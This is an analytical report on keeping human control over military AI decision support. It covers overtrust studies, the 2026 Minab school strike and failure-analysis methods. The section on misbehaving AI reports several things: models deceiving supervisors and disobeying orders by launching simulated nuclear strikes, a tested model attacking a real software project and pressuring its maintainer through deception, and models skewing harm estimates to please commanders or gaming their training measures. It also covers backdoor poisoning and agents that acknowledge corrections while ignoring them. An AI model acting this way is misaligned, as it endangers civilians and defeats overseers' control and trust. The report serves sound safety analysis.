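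*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people defer to a robot in simulated decisions to kill. Participants looked briefly at images of people, classified each as an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to launch a simulated drone strike. The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Their deference was understandable, because they could not look at the images again. The operator at the air base, with six tracks open, faces the same difficulty.

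Professional expertise gives only limited protection against erroneous AI advice. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. The group given correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while the group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial was small and not military, but it is closer to decision support than the older experiments, because the errors came as fluent written reasoning and the doctors had over ten minutes per case. Few such trials with serving military staff have been published.

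Over longer periods, people who rely on automation may lose the skill needed to check it. In Poland, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI aid for other procedures. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors had been exposed to the aid for only months. An operator who has supervised a reliable classifier for two years may have forgotten how a helicopter looks on raw radar, without anyone noticing until the classifier fails.

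### Displays and organisational pressure

Operators can misread a situation even when their display shows the correct information. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported it descending towards them. The display gave altitude as a number and did not show whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings during a surface battle. The Navy's investigation recommended displaying the rate of change. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that later inquiries blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Both explanations can be true, since an awkward display does the most harm when its users are already overloaded.

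Organisations can also make it easier for officers to agree with the machine than to overrule it. Officers have to explain why they removed a target from a recommended list, but usually not why they left one on. If commanders also track how many targets each officer processes per day, careful checking makes an officer look less productive.

The best-known allegation of nominal human control concerns Lavender, a program that Israeli forces used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and no outside inquiry has settled the matter.

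### Lost communications and enemy deception

The safeguards for a lost link can also fail. In August 2010, operators in Maryland lost their link to a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. A fault prevented its software from sending it home, and it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control about half an hour later. No attack was involved, but in war an enemy can choose when to jam a link, so an analyst cannot treat link failures as random events spread evenly over the year.

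Deception leaves the operator's link to the system intact but corrupts the information the operator receives. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach an AI-equipped sensor after engineers had spent days training it to recognise them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The sensor detected none of the eight. A human guard would have noticed a moving cardboard box at once, but only if the guard could see the ground without relying on the sensor.

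Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how an enemy may corrupt a model's training data or plant a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant such a behaviour in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which any operator would notice. A trigger that moved one entry up a ranked target list would be much harder to detect, although nobody has shown publicly that an enemy has done this to a military system.

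### AI-supported targeting in 2026

US forces used AI on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Maven Smart System, a data-fusion and decision support program built by Palantir, helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. O'Connor reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

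The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab was among the buildings hit on the first day. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Public information comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists and from satellite images.

Those accounts agree that the target data were old. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reports that it became separate between 2013 and 2016, but that nobody updated the target's label. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still marked the building as military when it reached Central Command (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*,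 2026). An official told The Intercept (2026) that the coordinates came from another defence agency and were long outdated, and sources for The Washington Post (2026) also pointed to an intelligence error.

The evidence about AI's role is much weaker. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They said that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude within Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes that AI suggested the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the compound was probably on a list that human analysts had built up over decades. Albergotti also argues that AI would have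 been unlikely to make this mistake, since a scan of public listings would have turned up the school. This is plausible but assumes that someone would have asked for the scan.

People had several chances to catch the error. An analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems holding the data were not connected, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that three sources told CNN the target-development platform carried repeated warnings to re-verify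 old intelligence, and that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency".

If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning and the organisation overrode it. The officers who approved the strike had formal authority and, because the target was a fixed building, probably enough time. They did not understand the situation accurately, and nobody acted on the warnings that could have corrected this. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that Central Command's civilian harm team, whose job was to look for such problems, had also shrunk from ten people to one before officials refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

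The pace of the strikes does not rule out careful review. As an illustration, 1,000 checks at five minutes each take about 83 hours, which seven analysts could complete in one 12-hour shift. A check that compares satellite images and searches public sources might take an hour, and the same list would then need 84 analysts. Software that produces targets faster raises the number of reviewers a headquarters needs, and a headquarters that adds the software without adding reviewers has chosen to check less. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

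Minab was a single strike, so it cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm there. Civilian harm rose when the AI was introduced, but too much else changes in a war for the rise alone to show that the software caused it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, a force cannot tell whether its tools are helping.

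### AI that misbehaves

In the cases so far, the software mostly did what its designers had built it to do. A system that uses a language model may also pursue a goal its operators did not intend, even without enemy interference. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that scores well on its trainers' chosen measure by learning to favour low-value targets, which are easy to confirm. A model may also skew its output towards what commanders want to hear, for instance by understating the likely civilian harm of an attack they favour. This second fault is worse for human control because the officer who must approve the attack relies on that estimate to decide whether to refuse.

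Researchers have observed such faults mainly in simulations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played nations choosing military actions. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Results varied widely by model, with LLaMA 3.1 averaging 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaging 0.90. A score for tolerance of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, a change that single-question tests would have missed. However, no human officer reviewed the choices, and the models were general-purpose products that no armed force had adapted. All three are now far behind the best available models.

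Disobedience is a more direct threat to control than bad advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) with 12 language models. Some of the models deceived their supervisors without being told to, and disobeyed the supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These were text simulations with no real weapons, and the models may have treated them as fiction.

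That explanation is harder to apply to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, an Anthropic model with its cyber safeguards switched off and access to the internet attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. When staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model's statements about right and wrong were a poor guide to its actions, which is a problem for any commander who hopes to predict a system's behaviour by questioning it. Newer models attacked less, but they also said more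 often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### Sahoo's six agent failures

An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a language model, that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with software tools or equipment. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes six ways in which people could lose control of military agents. Sahoo holds that four of them have no counterpart in traditional automation, and that the other two have a limited or partial one. If this is right, decades of accident reports are of little use to an analyst who has to examine an agent. Older cases exist for all six, however:

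| Failure | What happens | Counterpart according to Sahoo | An older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretive divergence** | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | None | Airbus crash near Strasbourg, 1992 |
| **Correction absorption** | The agent accepts a correction, then replans so that little changes | None | Airbus crash at Nagoya, 1994 |
| **Belief resistance** | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's instruction | None | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 |
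| **Commitment irreversibility** | Many small permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | Limited | Knight Capital's trading losses, 2012 |
| **State divergence** | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Partial | Grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, 1995 |
| **Cascade severance** | One agent's odd behaviour sets off defensive reactions in the others, and people lose the whole group | None | AT&T telephone failure, 1990 |

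Investigators of the Strasbourg crash thought the pilots had most likely entered "3.3" intentionally, to mean an angle of descent in degrees. The autopilot was in another mode and interpreted it as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The Patriot order to bring the launchers to "ready" went wrong in a similar way.

Sahoo illustrates correction absorption with an invented surveillance mission. A commander tells eight drones to disregard a false target, and one acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Human corrections also had little effect in a real accident at Nagoya, although the autopilot involved had no plan to preserve. The crew of an Airbus accidentally selected the mode for aborting a landing, then pushed the nose down to land. The autopilot kept adjusting the tail to push the nose up, cancelling out their efforts until the aircraft stalled and crashed,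 killing 264 people.

The 737 MAX case closely matches belief resistance. The aircraft's flight-control software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the nose to the airflow. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in 2018, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost the aircraft. A second crash followed five months later, and the two crashes killed 346 people. This conventional software resisted the crew's assessment, although Sahoo writes that a conventional sensor network cannot resist an operator's assessment.

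The older cases are just as close for the two failures where Sahoo concedes some resemblance. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of individually unremarkable orders in 45 minutes and lost about $440 million. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that its satellite navigation had lost its signal and that the ship was estimating its position from speed and heading. After more than 30 hours, the ship ran aground 17 miles off course while the display still showed it on track.

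The AT&T failure is the most instructive because no single machine was badly broken. A telephone switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault. When it returned to service, the messages it sent triggered a software bug in neighbouring switches, which reset and sent the same messages to others. The resets spread to 114 switches and disrupted long-distance calls for nine hours. Each switch was following a sensible rule for protecting itself, and Sahoo describes the same mechanism in a group of agents that come to treat each other as compromised.

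Sahoo's "None" is therefore too strong, and analysts can use the older accidents as a starting list of failures to look for. These accidents are a less complete guide to agents than to autopilots, for a reason Sahoo identifies. An autopilot in a given mode treats the same input the same way every time, so investigators could reproduce the error at Nagoya and engineers could change the rule behind it. An agent's response depends on the wording of the order and on everything the agent has read or sensed since the mission began. An enemy can plant false reports that change how the agent interprets a genuine command. Testing an order in one context is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will respond to the same order an hour later.

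The failures may also reinforce one another. In Sahoo's scenario, the drone that has gathered the most false evidence is also the one that most resists correction. The scenario is illustrative, and Sahoo does not measure how often any of the six failures occurs. Sahoo also proposes a way to score control during a mission, which belongs with the measures discussed later. The scenario points to a difficulty that the pilots at Nagoya did not have, because they could feel the aircraft resisting their inputs. An agent can acknowledge a correction clearly and politely and carry on almost as before, so its operator has to watch where the sensors are pointing and give the reply very little weight.

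## Question lists and tables of failure modes

The simplest way to find out what could go wrong in a new system is to go through a prepared list of questions about it. The next simplest is to list everything the system and its people do, including every exchange between them, and ask how each item could fail. Engineers usually record the answers in a table with one failure per row.

A question list draws on the experience of people outside the project, who may know of a danger the designers missed. A table of failure modes follows the structure of the system, so it can reveal failures that no list mentions. A team can start on either while the system exists only as a design.

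### The American list of 565 questions

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) list 565 "risk elements" for the US Navy, all phrased as questions. They work at CNA, the Navy's federally funded research centre. To compile the list, they read almost 200 documents chosen for their variety, including material from campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, national AI strategies, military targeting doctrine, and documents on self-driving cars, facial recognition and parole decisions.

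This reading produced 4,641 entries. The team removed duplicates and any concern that autonomy does not introduce, that has no legal or ethical aspect, or that nobody could measure or test. They sorted the rest into 13 "dimensions of autonomous decision-making", such as command and control, human-machine teaming, and mission duration and geographic extent. These are categories of risk, whereas the six NATO dimensions are properties of human control.

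Stumborg and colleagues chose not to rank the questions, because each question's importance depends on the operation. How often a concern appears in the literature is also a poor guide to its importance. For example, only two of the documents mentioned whether a system can recognise an act of surrender. The researchers then asked Defense Department specialists to comment on the list's structure and completeness. The specialists' comments are some evidence that the list is sensible, but nobody tested whether a team with the list finds more failures than a team without it.

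The list's main users are programme managers and commanders' legal advisers. Programme managers discard the questions that do not apply to their system and divide the rest into essential and desirable requirements. A small change of wording turns a question into a contract term. For example, "Can the system recognise a Red Cross?" becomes "The system shall recognise a Red Cross". Before an operation, a commander's legal adviser can go through the relevant questions again. If an answer is "no", someone must reduce the risk or accept it, but the system is not ruled out.

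Here are five of the questions, abridged, with answers for the fictional air base:

| Question | Answer for the base-defence system |
|---|---|
| Are there enough operators for the number of systems? | Yes, one operator for one system, but six open tracks are too many for that operator |
| If events move too fast to follow, can the operator end the engagement? | Only by vetoing every track or switching off the launcher, and either may let a real attacker through |
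| If the link is lost, can people prevent the system from making any targeting decision? | Unclear, because the software may have chosen its target before the link dropped |
| Can the operator set a minimum confidence for action without approval? | No |
| Can the system detect complacency in its operator? | No, though a log of vetoes might reveal it later |

The staffing question is about the number of systems, but the operator's workload comes from tracks, so a hurried team could answer "yes" without considering workload. The question about the lost link has a similar gap. A contractor could claim that a launcher meets the requirement even if it completes a countdown and fires after losing its link, because it is carrying out an earlier decision. Someone who knows the system has to reword such questions before they go into a contract.

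The list is also weaker on purely military failures, because the team left those to the department's existing procedures. An analyst at the air base would have to add a question about whether an enemy could disable the defence with a jammer.

### Shorter lists from Britain, Australia and Europe

The UK's Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit belongs to the second part of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on AI. It starts with five questions, which appear in a public guide, *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*:

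1. What are you trying to achieve?
2. Why are you using AI?
3. Who might the system affect, and how?
4. Where are people likely to use it?
5. How might it fail, and what would probably follow?

Each question has more detailed prompts. Under the first, a team has to describe any human decisions that the AI will replace, support or inform. At the air base, the team would have to write that a timer now fires the interceptor unless somebody objects. The prompts under the fifth question cover human and technical failures, misuse, and the effects of not using the system at all. Teams can start with what they know, record it in an evidence log and add to it as the project goes on.

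Next, the team identifies the stakeholders, meaning everyone who will use the system or be affected by it. The toolkit includes a tool for this, which also suggests how to approach each group. For the base-defence system, the stakeholders would include helicopter crews, the control tower and any neighbouring base with a similar system. Talking to them could reveal failures that the designers would not think of, such as a rescue flight that takes off without filing a plan. The team then turns to one-page question sheets, one for each of the ministry's five AI principles.

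An illustrative *Case Study* published with the guide applies these steps to software that recommends decisions to commanders. It also describes best and worst cases. In the worst case, a commander under time pressure follows the software's advice to order a strike, but the advice is based on flawed data about civilian movements. The proposed safeguards include showing the limits of the data, requiring extra checks before the software recommends an airstrike, and offering alternative courses of action.

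These measures are sensible, but the team seems to have overlooked a risk in its own description of the system. One benefit of the software is freeing several staff officers for other work, yet they might have been the ones who noticed that the data were wrong. The case does not cover who would check the recommendations once those officers had gone.

Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) arranges 20 topics under five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the method. Devitt also helped write the method, so this was not an independent test.

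The team examined an imagined command-and-control system modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research system with which one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. That many vehicles would usually need about 68 people, or four each. The team read documents, interviewed specialists and watched a demonstration of Allied IMPACT. They then went through all 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios about the most serious risks.

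In one scenario, a cyberattack disables the software while a single operator is managing 30 vehicles. Human control is then clearly nominal, because the operator learned to control the vehicles manually in training but has not done so for months, and the work would normally take about 120 people.

Gaetjens and colleagues also found that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the most helpful to a commander. An algorithm whose method is closer to human reasoning may be easier to check. They found, too, that a short menu of pre-set missions could prevent an operator from choosing a better plan. An analyst could easily miss this loss of freedom of choice because the software would be working as designed.

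The study took about three person-months of work, and the team still lacked time to review existing defence policy thoroughly. The team therefore proposed quickly rating each topic from 1 to 3, so that later teams could concentrate on the most important ones. This would save time, but a team would first rate the topics when it knew least about the system. It could easily give an unfamiliar danger a 1 and not examine it further.

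In May 2025 the European Defence Agency, an EU body, published a more technical list, the TAID Working Group's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025). It arranges risks by stage in a system's life and gives the possible damage, the properties to measure and some countermeasures for each. The entry on unreliable confidence information, for example, warns that a system may give high confidence to wrong predictions, and recommends tests with data that resemble real conditions as closely as possible.

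The main white paper, the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), describes the list as a basic set that a project can use to build its own. It recommends doing the assessment before the critical design review, so that the results can still change the design.

The list concentrates on data, models and hardware. Only one of its 19 risk headings, degradation of skills, is mainly about the system's users. The list proposes measuring that risk by transparency, which would not show whether an operator can still recognise a helicopter on raw radar. It puts network delays under hardware failures, to be measured by availability and maintainability. The white paper has a separate property called controllability, which includes meaningful human control, but the annex does not connect it with network delays. An analyst at the air base would have to make that connection, because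 a delayed veto is a failure of control.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest systematic methods in safety engineering. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949. A team divides the system into parts or functions and asks how each could fail. For each failure mode, the team fills in a table row with the causes, the immediate effect, the effect on the whole system, how people could detect it, existing safeguards and possible countermeasures. Most versions also score each row in a separate step.

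Listing a system's parts produces a very different table from listing its functions. The air base's team will write a row for a fogged camera lens if it lists parts, and a row for "tell drones from other aircraft" if it lists functions. That function can fail even when the lens is clean, because the classifier was never trained on images of helicopters at night. For AI, functions are usually the better starting point, since a trained model has few parts that an engineer can inspect individually.

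Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, adapted FMEA for AI at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The example table covers a self-driving factory vehicle. In one row, the vision system misinterprets its surroundings because of unfamiliar lighting, and the vehicle fails to detect a person in its path. The existing controls for this failure are human monitoring and basic visual alarms. In another row, contaminated training data make the vehicle behave unpredictably in particular situations.

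These tables list people mainly as safeguards. That is reasonable for a factory vehicle, but an analysis of human control needs to treat the operator's ability to intervene as a function, with its own rows for the ways it can fail. Otherwise the tables will list "human monitoring" as the safeguard against 20 different failures without anyone checking whether one person could deal with them.

*Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) includes human failures in its list of failure modes. Operators may trust the system too much or too little, ignore it, misunderstand its recommendations, or introduce errors. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) applies failure modes of this kind to AI aids for air and missile defence. One of its three scenarios concerns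 crews who distrust the AI. It divides an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and these four functions would suit the base-defence system well.

Tables of failure modes grow quickly. Nagy and Miller count 31 root causes of AI failure and at least 15 weapon functions, which makes at least 465 combinations to assess. At ten minutes each, that would take about 78 hours of meetings.

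They also describe a rule that could encourage nominal control. Navy reviewers must inspect the code of any software function they rate as critical, which is impractical for machine learning. If the designers add human involvement, the function gets a lower rating and the inspection is no longer required. Adding an operator who has two seconds per track could therefore avoid the inspection without making the weapon safer.

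Nagy and Miller propose a further table to check the human's role. It breaks the work into tasks and uses colours to rate how well the machine and the person can each do or support them. A task that only one of them can do is a weak point. The table also records whether the person can observe, predict and direct the machine. The colours are subjective, but choosing them forces the team to explain what the person would do. At the air base, "recognise a friendly helicopter" might be red for the classifier and green for the operator, but orange for the operator once six tracks are open.

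### Guide words

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, uses short prompts called guide words to help a team imagine failures. The British company ICI developed the method for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team takes one section of pipe, names a property such as flow, and combines it with words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Considering "reverse flow" might remind the team that liquid can run backwards if a pump stops while the tank above it is full.

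The method works equally well on commands. Applied to the operator's veto, the guide word "no" describes a veto that never arrives, "late" describes one that arrives after launch, and "other than" describes one that cancels the wrong track. The last could happen if a new track appears and the screen re-sorts its list just as the operator presses the button. An FMEA team that had listed the screen and the button as parts might find no fault in either and so miss the problem.

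Chambers adds guide words for AI, including "Misinterpretation", "Overconfidence" and "Drift". Applying "Overconfidence" to the factory vehicle's confidence in its own model, the team finds that the vehicle could attempt risky manoeuvres because it has overestimated its clearance. The suggested cause is poor validation of the confidence scores. Using "Drift", the team finds that the vehicle's performance could decline as its surroundings change.

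The new words are more specific than the old ones. "More" can apply to almost any property, and the team has to work out what it would mean. "Overconfidence" already names a failure, so it will help a team that knows little about AI, but the team is less likely to find a failure it did not expect. The new words are more useful if the team also applies them to people, for instance by looking for "Drift" in how carefully the operator checks tracks.

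The factory case, which Chambers regards as practical evidence for the adapted methods, is weak evidence because the worksheets are conceptual and were not compared with real incidents or another team's results. The case does illustrate a problem that defence analysts will meet, which is that two AI safeguards that learned from similar data may fail together. At the air base, for example, a second classifier might confirm the first one's mistake about a helicopter.

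### Exchanges between people and machines

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) presents a five-step method built around the points where people and machines exchange information or commands. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in a project.

The analyst first draws a diagram of who does what, with one lane for the people and another for the machine. Each side has its own loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Larwood and colleagues took the idea of pairing the loops from LaMonica and colleagues. The two loops may run at very different speeds. At the air base, the software might update its tracks every second while the operator takes four seconds over one check, so a label can change three or four times before the operator finishes judging it.

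In the second step, the analyst marks every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other. The software's proposal to fire is a decision in the machine's loop and becomes an observation in the operator's. The veto goes the other way, from an action by the operator to an observation by the launcher. At the air base this step also reveals a missing arrow, because the specification doesn't include any confirmation to the operator that the launcher has received a veto.

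The analyst then examines each exchange through one or more "lenses", which are sets of general questions. With the human-intent lens, the question is whether people use the output as the designer intended. The possible answers are use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The machine-behaviour lens has six questions:

| Property | Question | Possible failure at the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the response acceptable? | The classifier mislabels one track in 50 |
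| Bias | Is there a pattern in the unacceptable responses? | Most of the mislabelled tracks are helicopters |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same response? | A replay of the same track gives a different label |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? | Slight radar noise switches a label between "hostile" and "unknown" |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | A track seen only by radar appears as 97% certain |
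| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually in unfamiliar conditions? | The first snow of winter makes every label unreliable |

Accuracy and bias need separate questions because a classifier can be accurate overall and still consistently get one type of object wrong. Suppose two of every 100 tracks are helicopters, and the classifier wrongly labels both hostile but gets the other 98 tracks right. The classifier is 98% accurate, but a system that fires on tracks labelled hostile would fire on every helicopter.

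The fourth step is to rewrite the general failures for the specific system. The worked case is a fictional airport where an AI recommends the landing order to air traffic controllers. "Unstable output" becomes a recommended sequence that keeps changing. "Output that people cannot understand in time" becomes two failures, a recommendation that makes no sense to the controller and one that takes too much thought. The case was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft's crew declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

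Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. An incomprehensible recommendation might come from data at the edge of what the system can handle, or from a sequence that changes with every small change in the input. A controller who has seen several such recommendations may start to ignore them all (disuse), while another may accept them without understanding them (misuse). The distinction affects the choice of countermeasure, because training that encourages controllers to trust the system would reduce disuse but probably increase misuse.

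Other parts of the design can lessen or worsen a failure as it spreads. If a label flickers between "hostile" and "unknown", a filter that ignores brief changes will protect the operator from most of the confusion. But if every flicker restarts the countdown, the operator will not know how much time is left.

The method includes no way to rank the failures it finds, and Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for tracing them. Their airport case shows that an analyst can follow the steps, but it included no comparison with other methods and no check against real accidents, so it does not show that the steps find failures other methods miss. They present the method as a supplement to human factors work and safety engineering. Its main advantage for analysing human control is that every row starts from something that passes between a person and a machine, so an analyst cannot treat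 the person as just an entry in the "safeguards" column.

### Three rows for the base-defence system

The following rows combine the exchanges with the usual columns of an FMEA:

| Exchange | Failure mode | Possible causes | Effect | Countermeasures to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's veto to the launcher | The veto arrives after the countdown has ended | Several open tracks, a slow check, delay on the link | The system fires on a track that the operator had decided to spare | Show the last moment at which a veto will work; limit simultaneous countdowns |
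| Classifier's confidence to the operator | The screen shows high confidence in a wrong label | The camera never saw the track; the training data contained few helicopters | The operator checks other tracks first and never reaches this one | Show which sensors support the label; compare displayed confidence with results in trials |
| Console to launcher, in both directions | The link drops during a countdown | Jamming, a corroded connector | The launcher fires or holds fire under a rule that nobody has specified | Specify the rule; have the console and launcher exchange a regular signal and raise an alarm when it stops |

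The late veto can occur even if the operator is as fast as the designers assumed. Three four-second checks fit exactly into a 12-second countdown, but leave no time for the third veto to reach the launcher. With a half-second link delay, it arrives at 12.5 seconds. If the console displays "veto sent" rather than "veto received", the operator will believe the track is safe until the interceptor launches.

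The misleading confidence display is harder to notice because it is sensible to check the tracks with the lowest displayed confidence first. An operator who cannot check every track will probably do this, so a helicopter labelled hostile at 97% goes to the bottom of the list. Trials can reveal the fault. If the screen shows 95% for 100 tracks and only 80 turn out to be hostile, there are 20 mistakes where the operator expected five.

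The obvious countermeasure for the lost link is to make the launcher cancel its countdown when it detects the loss. Suppose it waits for three seconds of silence before treating the link as lost, so that brief interference does not disable the defence. If the link drops in the last three seconds of a countdown, the launcher will fire before it detects the loss. The countermeasure therefore leaves the last quarter of the countdown unprotected, and the row needs a second entry for that remaining failure.

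### Box-ticking and incomplete tables

A question list can turn into a form that people complete to get a project approved. One of the American questions is whether human control amounts to someone mindlessly pressing a "fire" button, and no programme manager is likely to answer "yes". Stumborg and colleagues intended their questions to be measurable and testable, and many are. For others, such as whether all commanders and users know the system's technical limitations, a team could easily tick "yes" but would find it difficult to prove.

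Studies of surgery provide some evidence of how much a checklist's effect depends on the way people use it. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists under a government policy. Superficial use may explain the difference, though the first study had no control group and may have overstated the benefit. Superficial use could do even more damage in defence, where teams use the questions to look for unknown failures rather than to remember known steps.

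A question list is less likely to become a box-ticking exercise if each answer must include evidence. For example, instead of "Can the operator stop a wrong shot?", which a team can answer with "yes", the list can ask "In which trial did an operator stop a wrong shot with six tracks open?", which requires a date and a result. Such questions take longer to answer, so a team will have to use fewer of them.

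Tables can also be incomplete, as different teams produce different ones. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two hospital groups carry out an FMEA of the same process for using two antibiotics. Fewer than one in five of the failures appeared in both groups' results. Potts and colleagues (2014) compared a healthcare version of FMEA with a structured "what if" method at a clinic for patients on blood thinners. FMEA identified 72 risks and the other method 61, and each identified fewer than half of the other's risks. The results also overlapped little with problems already known from investigations and staff interviews.

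These were small studies of medical processes, and some of the differences may come from wording or from where each team drew the boundaries. They are still a good reason not to treat one team's table as complete. An armed force could have two teams work separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. If each team finds 40 failures and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 10 = 160. The teams have found 70, so about 90 remain. The estimate assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, but both teams will find the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap, so the true total is probably higher.

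### Failures in which no part breaks

The most serious objection to tables of failure modes is that people can lose control of a system while every part works. In the second fatal Patriot shooting, the track was false, but the launchers went to "ready" as ordered and the automatic mode worked as designed, so an FMEA of the launcher would have found no fault.

One scenario by Gaetjens and colleagues involves no fault. A tired operator is working slowly, so the software takes over the routine task of assigning vehicles, as its designers intended. It follows a rule against reassigning any vehicle the operator has already given a task. When urgent missions arrive, the best-placed vehicles are busy with minor work, and each new assignment is a little worse than the last. By the time the operator notices, changing the assignments would disrupt too many missions already under way.

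A better choice of rows could expose these failures when they involve a single exchange, which is the main reason to list functions and exchanges rather than parts. A team that examined the Patriot order as an exchange, with "misinterpretation" as the guide word, might have asked what else "ready" could mean. Applying the guide word "more" to the number of open tracks would reveal the air base operator's overload.

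A table is less convincing for combinations of failures, because it normally considers one failure at a time and assumes that everything else is working. The 465 combinations of cause and function that Nagy and Miller counted would form 107,880 pairs, which would take a team about 1,800 hours to examine at one minute each. The second Patriot shooting required at least three conditions together. A team can examine only a small selection of combinations, and to choose them well it needs to know which commands, signals and assumptions depend on one another, which the rows of a table do not show.

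## Models of the control structure

Analysts can trace the dependencies that a table of failure modes leaves out by drawing a model of the control structure. The model shows who can give commands to whom, what each learns in return, and what each must believe to decide well.

The main method that uses a model of the control structure is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed since 2004. It starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the reasons a command might go wrong.

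### Accidents in which every part works

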